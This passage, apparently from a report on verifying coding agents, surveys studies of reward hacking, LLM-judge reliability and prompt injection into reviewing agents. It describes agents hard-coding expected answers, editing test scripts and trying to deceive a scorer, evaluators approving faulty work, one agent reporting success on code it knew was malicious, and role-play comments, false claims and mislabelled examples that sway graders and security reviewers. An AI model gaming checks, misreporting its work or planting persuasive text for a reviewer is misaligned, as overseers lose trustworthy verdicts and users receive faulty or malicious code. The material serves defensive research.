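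Asking a language model to write test inputs directly works badly because the inputs tend to be small. When these were the only tests, 92% of the Qwen programs that passed on the hardest problems were wrong. HardTests adds inputs generated by programs that the model writes, including some designed to break plausible but flawed solutions. It also rejected only 8% of Qwen's correct programs, while the TACO tests rejected about a fifth, so HardTests doesn't catch more wrong programs just by being stricter.

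To see how this affects training, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with each suite as the reward, and tested the models on 105 new problems. The share solved on a single attempt went from 38.5% before training to 37.0% with TACO and 39.4% with HardTests. The share solved within ten attempts rose from 56% to 57% with TACO and 65% with HardTests. The single-attempt differences are too small to mean much with only 105 problems, which is consistent with Zhang's finding that leaky tests did little harm. The gap at ten attempts is more convincing, but it amounts to eight problems and comes from one run per suite.

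### Hard-coded answers and edited tests

The wrong programs discussed so far were mostly honest mistakes. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) studied agents that could easily cheat. It used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The agent worked on each problem for up to ten minutes in a directory that contained the problem, a solution file, a testing script and most of the tests. It could read and edit all of these, so it could copy expected answers into its solution, have the solution read them from the test file, or rewrite the tests. Gabor and colleagues kept 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem, out of the directory and didn't tell the agents about them.

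On the 145 problems with sound tests, hard-coding was rare. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 did it three times, Codex with GPT-5 once and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never. On the other nine problems, whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem, the counts were three, four and two respectively, a far higher rate. One of these problems asked for any pair of numbers that met a condition, but for one input the tests accepted only the pair (20250126, 1), which a program without hard-coding has almost no chance of producing. False negatives in a verifier can therefore encourage cheating, because legitimate solutions can't pass.

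On 21% of the sound problems, Claude Code also wrote what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions. One solved tiny cases by brute force and printed 0 for everything larger, because the agent guessed that most large tests had that answer. Gabor and colleagues class these solutions as misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, since they may be the agent's best effort at a problem it couldn't solve.

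The study compared three ways of catching reward hacks and heuristic solutions, one of which was held-out tests. These flagged 14 submissions that had passed the visible tests. Seven were reward hacks and three were heuristics, but four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones. The held-out tests were a random part of the same suite as the visible tests, so they couldn't cover any kind of input the suite lacked. This method also misses agents that cheat but still fail the visible tests. Claude Code hard-coded only some of the answers, and at least two of its three hard-coding attempts on sound problems failed the visible tests.

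Edit detection flagged six submissions, all from Gemini CLI. In five, the agent had deleted the testing script after its solution passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had edited the script to remove the time limit, but its solution was also correct under the original script. Edit detection therefore found no undeserved passes in this experiment, and it cannot detect hard-coding. However, it takes few resources to run and would be more useful with agents that tamper more often.

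The LLM judge read the problem and the final solution, but not the tests. The sound problems had only four reward hacks by Codex and Claude Code. GPT-5 as the judge caught all four and raised one false alarm, and two older models made no errors. On the nine flawed problems, GPT-5 missed two hacks and raised two false alarms. Both misses involved an incorrect test that the judge couldn't see, so code written to match that test may have looked like an ordinary mistake. Gabor and colleagues reviewed by hand only the submissions that some method had flagged, plus a few spot checks, so their count would probably not include a hack that fooled every method.

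A judge has an easy job here because a list of hard-coded answers is visible in the code, while a subtle bug may not be. The result therefore doesn't show that LLM judges are good at deciding whether code is correct. Gabor and colleagues also expect detection to be harder in large codebases, and note that the judges in *ImpossibleBench* did much worse on SWE-bench than on LiveCodeBench. They suggest hidden tests as a cheap first filter. (Such tests also can't obey instructions hidden in the code, as a reviewing agent might.)

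### A reviewing agent that uses the program

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system in which three Claude agents build a complete application from a prompt of one to four sentences. A planner expands the prompt into a product specification, a generator builds the application one feature at a time, and an evaluator judges each stage.

Before the generator writes any code for a stage, it proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree. For one stage of a game-making application, the agreement listed 27 criteria. The agents communicate by writing files for each other to read. After the generator writes the code, the evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser as a user would, and also checks the database. It then grades the work on several criteria. If any score is below the minimum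 for that criterion, the stage fails and the generator receives a detailed list of faults.

Agreeing on criteria in advance makes it harder for either agent to redefine success later. But the generator helps write the criteria, so an omission that the evaluator misses at this stage may never be caught.

Early versions of the evaluator found genuine problems but then decided they were minor and approved the work. They also tested superficially and missed bugs in unusual cases. The engineer spent several rounds reading the logs, finding judgements that seemed wrong and rewriting the evaluator's instructions before its grading seemed reasonable. Even then, the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

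An evaluator that finds a fault and approves the work anyway still produces a false positive, because the verdict is what counts in the pipeline. A team that measures only how many bugs its reviewing agent mentions can therefore overestimate how well the agent protects the codebase.

For the game maker, the engineer also ran a single agent on the same prompt. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system's game was playable, but cost more than 20 times as much to produce. This is one engineer's account, not a controlled trial, and the three-agent system also had a planner and far more computation, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the evaluator contributed. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5, the engineer reduced the evaluator to a single pass at the end and found it unnecessary for tasks the new model could do reliably alone.

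### Telling correct code from nearly correct code

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) used a more controlled setup to measure how well models judge code without running it. They used reinforcement learning to train verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. For each contest problem, a verifier saw two to five candidate programs, exactly one of which passed all the tests, and earned a reward for picking that one. In the training examples, the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests. Random guessing would be right about 32% of the time.

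| Test set | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems, otherwise like the training data | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Programs written by stronger models | 46% | 67% | 84% |
| Wrong programs that pass 70–90% of the tests | 41% | 53% | 67% |
| Edits that play on known biases of LLM judges | 41% | 65% | 84% |

The largest verifier coped well with programs from stronger models and with edits meant to mislead it, but it struggled much more with wrong programs that were nearly right. Raising the reasoning limit during training from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens improved its score from 73% to 88% on ordinary problems and from 55% to 67% on the nearly correct programs. Voting over several answers from the same verifier helped only slightly.

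The drop on nearly correct programs matters for the date parser because its reviewing agent receives only functions that have passed all the visible tests. An FPR measured on a random sample of wrong functions is therefore probably too low. Suppose the suite accepts 30% of wrong functions, and the reviewer accepts 20% of wrong functions in general but 50% of those that passed the suite. Together they accept 15% of wrong functions, whereas multiplying the two general rates would give 6%.

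These verifiers also had an easier task than a reviewing agent, since one candidate was always correct and they never had to reject everything. Because of the cost, Venkatkrishna and colleagues didn't use them to train a generator, so the results don't show how reliable the verifiers would be against a policy that learns their weaknesses.

### Does the author's name change the verdict?

A reviewing agent's verdict can depend on who supposedly wrote the code, when it should depend on the code alone. An independent researcher gave three open-weight models (Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b) short Python functions, each in a correct and a buggy version, and had them choose between merging a function and testing it first. The researcher changed the name of the supposed author without changing the code.

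When no author was named, Qwen's probability of merging was 0.16 for correct functions and 0.09 for buggy ones. Naming Claude Opus 4.6 as the author raised the probability by 0.19 on average, more than twice the difference between correct and buggy code. Qwen was more cautious about its own model family than about others. gpt-oss became more cautious whenever an author was named, but least so for models from OpenAI, which also made gpt-oss. The reviewers ranked authors differently and did not consistently prefer models from their own country.

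The experiment used only 63 functions, all written by one model, and the reviewers answered without reasoning first. When Qwen received its instructions in Polish, the effect of naming Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 0.03. So the size of the effect is very uncertain, but a team loses little by removing the author's name before review.

### Does a second reviewer help?

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) added reviewers to a coding agent step by step. All agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the first experiment used 105 LiveCodeBench tasks.

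| Method | Agents | Tasks solved | Hard tasks solved (of 57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| The agent reviews its own code | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One separate reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| Three reviewers and a fourth that combines their reviews (MARS) | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| One reviewer and one critic | 3 | 87% | 43 |

In the last method, the critic examines the reviewer's review instead of writing its own. The reviewer and critic exchange comments for up to five rounds, until they agree. The coding agent edits its code only after this exchange, and the process repeats until the reviewer and critic agree immediately that nothing is wrong.

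A second independent reviewer did not help. Qiu and Gill attribute the critic's success to its interaction with the reviewer, but the methods also differ in how often the coding agent can revise its work. The agent edited once with one or two independent reviewers, had up to two rounds of review with MARS, and could continue for longer with a critic. The scores rise in the same order, so extra revisions could explain part of the gain. The critic's lead over MARS is also uncertain, because the paper reports MARS's score as 85% in the text but 82% in the results table.

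Interaction can also make reviews worse. On 100 real code changes, the reviewer and critic together scored 0.457 out of 1 for matching human reviewers' criticisms, below a single reviewer's 0.495. In one case, the critic found a real bug, but the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code. The critic gave in, and the bug was dropped from the review. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. They then required the critic to label each objection as backed by specific code or only a concern, and the reviewer to cite code when answering a concern. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of any method they tested. However, they seem to have diagnosed the problem on the same 100 changes they used for the final score, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new changes.

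On 500 SWE-bench tasks, the reviewer and critic raised the share solved from 71.6% to 75.2%, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one task, the critic led the coding agent from the symptom of a bug to its cause. In another, the reviewer raised a speculative concern, the critic did not challenge it, and the coding agent made an unnecessary change that failed the tests.

*When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compares single reviewing agents with teams of specialist agents on 328 changes to Java code, using GPT-4o-mini throughout. One team, Hydra Reviewer, has 18 agents that each look at one aspect of quality, such as security or naming. Its single-agent counterpart receives all 18 sets of instructions in one prompt. LLM judges rated 56% of the single agent's comments as accurate, compared with 49% for the team, which used 29 times as many tokens.

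A second pair of systems, whose agents could use tools, gave a more mixed result. The team's comments were accurate more often than the single agent's (75% against 64%), but fewer of them asked for a concrete improvement (80% against 98%). These scores come from LLM judges and an old, small model, and they describe comments rather than decisions to approve or reject. Because the specialists divided the work among themselves, Li and colleagues tested whether specialisation helps, not whether two reviewers should check the same thing.

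### Why the reviewers' errors have to differ

Suppose a team lets a change through only if two reviewing agents approve it, and each agent approves 5% of wrong changes (its FPR). If their errors are independent, both approve a wrong change 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If they err on exactly the same changes, both approve 5% of wrong changes, and the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

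Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. With f as the FPR of each reviewer, the share of wrong changes that both approve is

$$f^2 + \rho f(1-f)$$

The table applies this to the hard task from earlier, where the coding agent is right 1% of the time and each reviewer accepts 95% of correct changes.

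| Reviewers | Wrong changes approved | Correct changes approved | Approved changes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 95% | 16% |
| Two, independent errors | 0.25% | 90% | 78% |
| Two, correlation of 0.21 | 1.2% | 91% | 42% |
| Two, identical errors | 5% | 95% | 16% |

The value of 0.21 is the average correlation between the errors of ten LLM judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which calculates that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for the effective number of judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the same answer. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so no number of judges with this correlation would provide more information than about 4.8 independent ones. The judges in the study didn't specifically review code, so for code the 0.21 is only an illustration.

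Choosing more accurate judges doesn't necessarily make their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, even those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accurate models share more errors, as do models with the same developer or base architecture. Using a different type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with a cheaper and faster kind of model on rubric scoring and found that their errors were still correlated.

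There is less evidence about code review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. A different model therefore seems to add somewhat more than a second run of the same one. But these figures cover only what the reviewers found, and two reviewers with different findings can still miss the same bug.

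Voting can also fail when models share errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, who describe a "popularity trap" in which several models vote for the same wrong program. Selecting for diversity instead recovered up to 95% of the gain a fully independent group would have achieved. *The Specification as Quality Gate* also describes a pipeline for hardware code in which a second agent accepted the first one's errors because both had learned from similar data.

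Combining tests with a reviewing agent is more promising than using two similar reviewers, because running a program and reading it can fail for different reasons. Both can still miss the same error, for example if neither the test author nor the reviewer of a leap-year function thinks of century years. A generator that trains against both will earn reward for exactly the errors that both miss.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. For the date parser, the team could collect 200 functions that the ground truth check has shown to be wrong and give them to both reviewers. If each reviewer has an FPR of 5%, both would approve an average of 0.5 of these functions if their errors were independent, and about ten if their errors were identical.

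## How can prompt injection carry the generator's text into the verdict?

The tests for `parse_date` only run the code, so nothing the coding agent writes about the function affects them. But a reviewing agent's verdict can depend on any part of the text it reads, including parts unrelated to how the function works.

### One stream of text

The pipeline puts the team's reviewing instructions, the specification and the submitted change into the reviewing agent's context window as one sequence of tokens. Markers usually show where each part begins, but the model gives the parts different authority only because it was trained to. Nothing enforces the difference the way an operating system stops one program from writing to another's memory. A sentence in the submission can therefore influence the verdict much as a sentence from the team does.

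Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *The Compliance Paradox*, describe the problem as a gap between two views of the same code. A compiler ignores comments and treats the names of variables as arbitrary labels. A language model reads the comments and takes the names as words with meanings. If V(x) is the information that each of them extracts from a submission x, the attack surface S is whatever only the language model picks up:

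$$S = V_{\text{LLM}}(x) \setminus V_{\text{comp}}(x)$$

Changes confined to S leave the program's behaviour as it was, so the tests give the same result with or without them.

In the date-parser pipeline, S includes comments, variable names and text in code branches that never run. The reviewer may also read documentation, the commit message and the coding agent's description of the change. If the reviewer is an agent with tools, every file it opens also enters its context window, as do the output and error messages from any program it runs.

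In the earlier example with a 30% success rate, 89% of the accepted functions were correct. If text in the submission raises the reviewer's FPR from 5% to 70%, that share falls to 37%, even though the code is no worse.

An injected comment is also unusually reusable, because it can accompany any wrong function on any task. Adding a second reviewer may not help much, since both reviewers read the same comment and are likely to make the same mistake.

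### Instructions, claims and style

A comment that tells the reviewer to approve the change is a prompt injection if the reviewer complies. If a description falsely claims that the function handles century years, the reviewer still does its assigned job but relies on a false statement. Judges can also favour an answer for its length, confidence or neat formatting, or accept an opening phrase that introduces reasoning but makes no claim.

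Commands and false claims need different remedies. A reviewer that ignores every command in a submission may still believe a false claim. It can't ignore every claim as well, because an honest description often explains things that the code alone doesn't show. Commands and claims can also be hard to separate in practice. For example, a comment containing sample verdicts gives no command, but it can change how the reviewer does its task.

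### Who puts the text there?

An outsider may have written the injected text. If the coding agent looks up date formats on the web and copies code along with its comments, it unintentionally passes the outsider's text to the reviewer.

The generator may also be compromised. An attacker could have altered the coding agent's instructions, or could be changing its output before the reviewer sees it. A person who submits hostile code directly is in much the same position.

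Reward pressure can produce prompt injection without an attacker. If the coding agent happens to write a comment that makes the reviewer more likely to approve, GRPO reinforces the comment along with the rest of the answer.

### Graders that follow the submission

Sahoo and colleagues tested nine language models as graders of student programs in Python, C, C++ and Java. They took real submissions, averaging 45 to 50 lines, and added text in places that don't affect execution. Each model graded the submissions with and without the added text, using samples of 650 for the larger models and 2,500 for the lighter ones. On 500 ordinary submissions, the scores from their grading procedure correlated at 0.92 with human grades.

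The study tested 17 strategies, ranging from disguised variable names to appeals to authority, and counted a grader as swayed if the score rose by more than 15% of the total marks. Role play, in which the added text assigns the grader a new persona, did the most damage. The right-hand column below is derived from the reported differences between role play and the average strategy.

| Grader | Swayed by role play | Average over all strategies |
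|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92% | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 30% | 25% |

(For GPT-5 the two figures are identical in every programming language, which suggests that it faced only the role-play text.)

Role play is prompt injection in the strict sense, since the graders adopted a role that the submission gave them. Most strategies worked far less often, so the figures of over 95% are for the best attack against the weakest graders. The measure also depends on how strictly a grader marks. One that already gives a program 90 out of 100 can't raise the score by 15 points, so a generous grader can look more robust than it is.

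Sahoo and colleagues conclude that training models to be helpful makes them too obedient to grade, and that more capable models are more vulnerable. But their results don't show a clear relationship between vulnerability and size. The most vulnerable grader has 8 billion parameters, while one with 120 billion is among the most resistant. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 Mini resists only because it is worse at following complex instructions, but they didn't test this explanation.

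GPT-5 was also much easier to sway in C++ (91%) than in Python (62%). Sahoo and colleagues attribute the difference to the long comment blocks that C++ allows. But Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-8B were slightly easier to sway in Python, so the cause may be specific to certain models.

None of the graders ran the code. According to Sahoo and colleagues, the worst-affected ones often gave full marks to programs that don't compile, which any test suite would have rejected. The date-parser pipeline does have a test suite, but if a wrong function passes it, the reviewing agent's judgement is the only check left.

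### Comments that get malicious code past a security check

Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025) studied what an attacker can achieve by changing a coding agent's output in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*. They built three systems: a coder alone, a coder with a tester that wrote and ran its own tests, and a coder and tester with a reviewer that checked the code for correctness before testing. Each system solved the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval.

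After the coder wrote its solution, the attack inserted a function designed to send a password file to an outside address. This is code injection, and it does not yet involve any attempt to influence anyone's judgement. The attack happened either once per problem or after every draft. Bowers and colleagues counted it as successful if the function remained at the end. The table shows the results with GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over three runs.

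| System | Problems solved without an attack | Inserted once: attack succeeds | Inserted after every draft: attack succeeds | Model calls without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 95% | 100% | 100% | 164 |
| Coder and tester | 96% | 92% | 100% | 347 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | 95% | 1.4% | 6.7% | 529 |

The tester offered almost no protection, because the inserted function didn't change the answers that the tests checked. A single insertion disappeared only if the solution failed its tests and the coder wrote a new one, so insertions survived less often with weaker coders. With the 7-billion-parameter models Code Llama and Mistral, which often failed the tests, a single insertion survived only 24% and 27% of the time.

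The reviewer caught nearly all the insertions when it ran on GPT-4.1-mini, even though its instructions didn't mention security. With the two smaller models, it let through about 95% of repeated insertions, so the protection came from the model at least as much as from the arrangement of agents.

Bowers and colleagues then returned to the coder and tester and added a security agent that checked the final code only for security problems. With GPT-4.1-mini, the agent approved 99% of clean solutions and none that contained the malicious function. It also caught every version of the function they had scrambled to make it hard to read. Adding comments was much more effective at getting past the agent.

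| Text added to the malicious function | GPT-4.1-mini | Mistral 7B | Code Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| False comments about whether the code runs (three versions) | 2–43% | 0–5% | 69–88% |
| Examples of functions with security labels, most of them wrong | 72% | 87% | 48% |

The percentages are the shares of malicious solutions that the security agent approved. The false comments work as claims about the code. The mislabelled examples, which the paper calls poisoned, are closer to prompt injection, because models commonly learn a task from examples in their instructions, and the agent judged the code it was checking the way the examples were labelled. Mistral resisted the false claims almost completely but was the most vulnerable to the examples, so resistance to one kind of text is weak evidence of resistance to another.

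Without any added text, Code Llama approved 73% of clean solutions and 63% of malicious ones. It hardly told them apart, so its 48% doesn't mean that it was a safer judge.

The programs were single functions, and a function that sends out a password file is conspicuous in a solution to a short exercise. A real repository would give an attacker more places to hide it. But the models were small, and Bowers and colleagues didn't try to improve the security agent's instructions, so the 72% isn't an estimate of how current reviewers would perform. The comparison is still useful because the malicious function stayed essentially the same and only the text around it changed.

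### Text that arrives as a colleague's report

An agent can trust an outsider's text more when another agent passes it on. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studied systems in which several agents browse, read files and run programs, usually under an orchestrator, an agent that decides who acts next. The user asked for the contents of a web page or file that an attacker had written to look like an error report. The agent that opened it passed the report to the orchestrator, which treated it as reliable information from another agent and had a different agent run the attacker's program.

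The tests covered AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. In the main web attack, the systems ran the malicious program 45% to 64% of the time, averaged over models. (Averaging the rates for individual models in the same table gives somewhat higher figures, about 49% to 77%.) The rates varied widely. MetaGPT, for example, ran the program in 90% of trials with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

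For comparison, Triedman and colleagues tried three established forms of indirect prompt injection, in which a web page contains commands for the model that reads it. These succeeded in at most 1% of trials. GPT-4o never ran a malicious program when the user asked for one directly. But the same models often acted on a plausible error report, so a low success rate for familiar injections can give a team false confidence.

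In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised that the program was malicious and wrote warnings into the code. But it reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. This failure resembles that of the evaluator in the previous section, which found bugs but approved the work anyway.

The experiment measured which programs the agents ran, not what a reviewer approved, but injected text can reach a reviewer by the same route in a code pipeline. If the coding agent summarises a web page in its description of `parse_date`, the reviewer sees the summary as the coding agent's own statement and may have no way of knowing that the content came from an outsider.

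In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined compromised agents more directly. They tested ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse, three systems in which agents design, write and test software together. The 480 test cases combined 40 harmless software requests with 12 malicious behaviours, such as recording keystrokes. In one scenario, the user added the malicious request, while in the other, the user's request was innocent and the attacker had altered some agents' instructions. All agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

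| System | Malicious user | Compromised agents |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% | 71% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 84% |
| AgentVerse | 71% | 45% |

The figures are the percentages of cases that produced working malicious software. Those for compromised agents are from the most effective combination of agents. GPT-4o labeled what was malicious, and its labels matched those of human evaluators 86% of the time.

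Wang and colleagues think much of the pattern comes from how text moves through each system. MetaGPT passes the user's request only to its first agent, while the other two systems send it to all their agents. AgentVerse's agents discuss their work in groups, which makes it harder for one compromised agent to control a whole phase. The experiment didn't vary these features separately, so other differences between the systems could also be responsible.

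In *Shadows in the Code*, compromised coding or testing agents did more harm than compromised design agents. An attacker who compromises a testing agent has taken over part of the discriminator. The software still performed its legitimate task about as well, so checking whether the application worked would not have revealed the attack. The paper measures the whole system's output, so it doesn't show how often an honest reviewer would have approved it.

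### Reviewers of real projects

Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, tested automated reviewers that real software projects use. They first tested the effect of framing, the way a task is presented, by giving six models 247 source files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files in which developers had fixed them. One condition used a neutral prompt, and another used a prompt asserting that the file did not contain the vulnerability in question.

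| Model | Vulnerable files accepted: neutral | Vulnerable files accepted: described as secure | Fixed files accepted: neutral | Fixed files accepted: described as secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3% | 96% | 3% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 25% | 4% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4% | 11% | 12% | 29% |

With a neutral prompt, the models raised an alarm about almost every file, whether or not developers had fixed it. The reassurance made them less ready to raise any alarm. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Youden's J (TPR minus FPR) even rose, from 0.02 to 0.21, so it separated the two groups better than before. But it also accepted about nine times as many vulnerable files, which is what matters to an attacker. (About a quarter of a sample of alarms on fixed files pointed to other genuine bugs, so the models were not quite as indiscriminate as the table suggests.)

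An attacker usually can't rewrite the reviewer's prompt but does control the description of a change. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore ran their main experiment on isolated copies of 20 open-source projects whose maintainers rely on Claude Code or CodeRabbit, a specialised reviewing service. For each of 33 known vulnerabilities, they created a change that undid the security fix. With a bare description, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 such changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. CodeRabbit accepted the other three because of a bug in its software.

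Simple claims hardly helped the attacker. Across 264 tests, false statements about the author's expertise, the correctness of the code or the purpose of the change turned only one rejection into an approval, and that approval didn't recur in five repeat reviews. Some claims backfired. Claude Code detected that a stated purpose contradicted the code, and it treated credentials in code comments as suspicious. In one case, it rejected a change with a misleading description after accepting the same change with a bare description.

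More specific arguments were much more effective. A language model wrote a description with technical arguments for the change, and this alone got 8 of 17 changes past Claude Code and 7 of 16 past CodeRabbit. When the reviewer rejected a change, the language model revised the description to address the reviewer's objections and tried again, up to ten times. After these revisions, Claude Code had approved all 17 changes and CodeRabbit 15 of 16. One description contained a bogus mathematical proof that users couldn't bypass the access controls, and the reviewer gave the change 10 out of 10 for security.

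Chance alone doesn't explain the approvals, which held in 76% of repeat reviews by Claude Code and 66% by CodeRabbit. Resubmitting rejected changes without revising them was also much less effective. When Alexopoulos and colleagues removed the descriptions, and where necessary the commit messages and comments, the reviewers again rejected every change they had initially rejected, which indicates that the text was responsible for the approvals.

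This was a controlled experiment, not an attack on a live project, and the descriptions persuaded the reviewers with false arguments rather than commands. The weakness is still serious because the attacker could practise on a private copy for less than $2 per attempt, and the real reviewer would see only the final version. The one change that never got past CodeRabbit contained a dangerous function call, which CodeRabbit flagged every time, whatever the description said.

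An ordinary revision loop gives a coding agent the same opportunity. After receiving the reviewer's objections, the agent can repair the code or rewrite the explanation. Alexopoulos and colleagues instructed their model to rewrite the explanation. A coding agent without such instructions may not be particularly inclined to do so, but the loop rewards either response if the reviewer accepts it.

### Do generators learn to do this themselves?

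All of these attacks came from people deliberately trying to mislead a model. The closest example from training is in *Gaia2*, where an agent uses simulated smartphone apps, such as a calendar and a messaging service. The verifier compares each action that changes something with a reference action. It requires exact matches for details such as the identity of an email, and uses an LLM judge for free text such as the content of a message.

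The weakness appeared in search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts. In a published example, the agent had to find which contact shared the most calendar events with the user. It sent a message full of nested template code that never named anyone, and the judge accepted it. The researchers added a check on the message's style, which stopped the exploit in later runs.

This was reward hacking through text, and nobody had planted it. But the message gave the judge no instructions. It seems to have confused the judge, perhaps because the code looked likely to produce the right answer, so it resembles "Thought process:" more than prompt injection. *Gaia2* doesn't report how often the exploit occurred or how many training runs developed it.

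Exposure, a pattern's propensity multiplied by the verifier's FPR on it, helps explain why learned injection might be rare. Suppose a comment containing an injection gets 72% of wrong functions approved, the rate that the mislabelled examples reached with GPT-4.1-mini. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, no exploit took off with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step of 256 answers. To reach 1.92, the coding agent would already have to write such a comment in about 1% of its answers. If it did so once in 10,000 answers, it would be rewarded for the comment only about once every 54 steps. The 72% and 1.92 figures come from very different experiments, so this is only a rough guide.

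Before training, an agent is much more likely to make false or exaggerated claims than to write an injected instruction. A coding agent usually describes its work, and often says that it has finished and that everything works. Training can reinforce the wording that most convinces the reviewer, even if the agent never writes an instruction. In Lyu and colleagues' pair C, the policy adopted an unsupported claim of a proof rather than a fake system message, which resembles an injection. However, the judge also accepted the claim three times as often as the message, which may help explain the result.

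A more capable generator may not need to find an exploit by chance if it can reason about how its work will be scored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation tried to deceive a scorer that they wrongly believed was reading their transcripts. This is evidence that the agents tried to influence a judge, but not that training had rewarded a successful injection. For now, the evidence that generators can learn prompt injection comes mainly from two separate findings: injected text can change verdicts, and training reinforces whatever changes them.

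## Can the discriminator be trained or patched to keep up?

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) argues that no fixed verifier can guide a coding agent indefinitely. Tests, rubrics and judges only approximate what a user wants, partly because users often can't say what they want until they see a result that gets it wrong. A generator that keeps improving against a fixed verifier will eventually exploit the difference between what the verifier rewards and what the user wants, so the verifier has to improve too.

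The team rates verifiers on scalability (how cheaply they produce verdicts), faithfulness (how much of the user's intent the verdicts capture) and robustness (how reliable the verdicts remain when a generator optimises for them). Most verifiers do well on only two. Tests are cheap and fairly robust but capture little of the intent. LLM judges are cheap and capture more of it but are easier to exploit, and expert reviewers are too expensive to use in training.

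The Qwen Team's conclusion that reward hacking is inevitable goes further than its evidence. The team cites Skalse and colleagues, who stressed that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. It also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it behaves correctly. But the theorem doesn't show that a given imperfect verifier fails as the generator improves. In the rubric experiments described earlier, larger policies exploited the weak medical judge about as much as a small one did.

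### Four rewards and a monitor

*The Verification Horizon* describes rewards for four kinds of work, including changes to existing repositories, where the reward comes from tests. The team takes a merged change from GitHub, separates the fix from its tests, and keeps the task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. An agent then removes tasks whose instructions are unclear or don't match the tests. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on two variants of SWE-bench and similar results on a third.

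For web pages, the team first used judges that looked at screenshots and source code. The policy learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its scores. The team then switched to a judge that grades frames from a recording of the page in use. To make the recording, one model plans a list of clicks and keystrokes, and a live browser carries them out. The new judge led to higher test scores without the growth in code length.

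For everyday programming, users judge the assistant's work. A language model labelled, by how the engineer reacted, about 536,000 rounds of conversation between engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20% of the reactions were negative and 3.5% were positive. Training on this feedback raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 percentage points. For long projects that no test suite could cover, an agent inspects the finished codebase and grades it against the specification. Training on data this agent selected worked better than training on a random sample.

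On the repository tasks, the team had already deleted later commits from the project histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. Some agents still cheated by looking for the original fix online. Attempts that retrieved a solution this way passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts.

The team therefore added a monitor that checks the agent's commands, network requests and edits during training and penalises suspicious patterns. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent examines a sample of attempts and adds any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. In the table, a solution that passes the tests counts as clean if it doesn't trigger the monitor and hacked if it does.

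| Benchmark | Clean, trained without monitor | Clean, trained with monitor | Hacked, trained without monitor | Hacked, trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% | 65.0% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% | 66.3% | 23.8% | 0.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% | 50.3% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| Average | 40.2% | 60.5% | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The average share of solutions passing the tests, clean and hacked combined, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. A team that looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

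However, the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so any shortcut it misses counts as clean. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of updating the list from the effect of having one. The result is good evidence for monitoring but weaker evidence that a verifier must keep changing.

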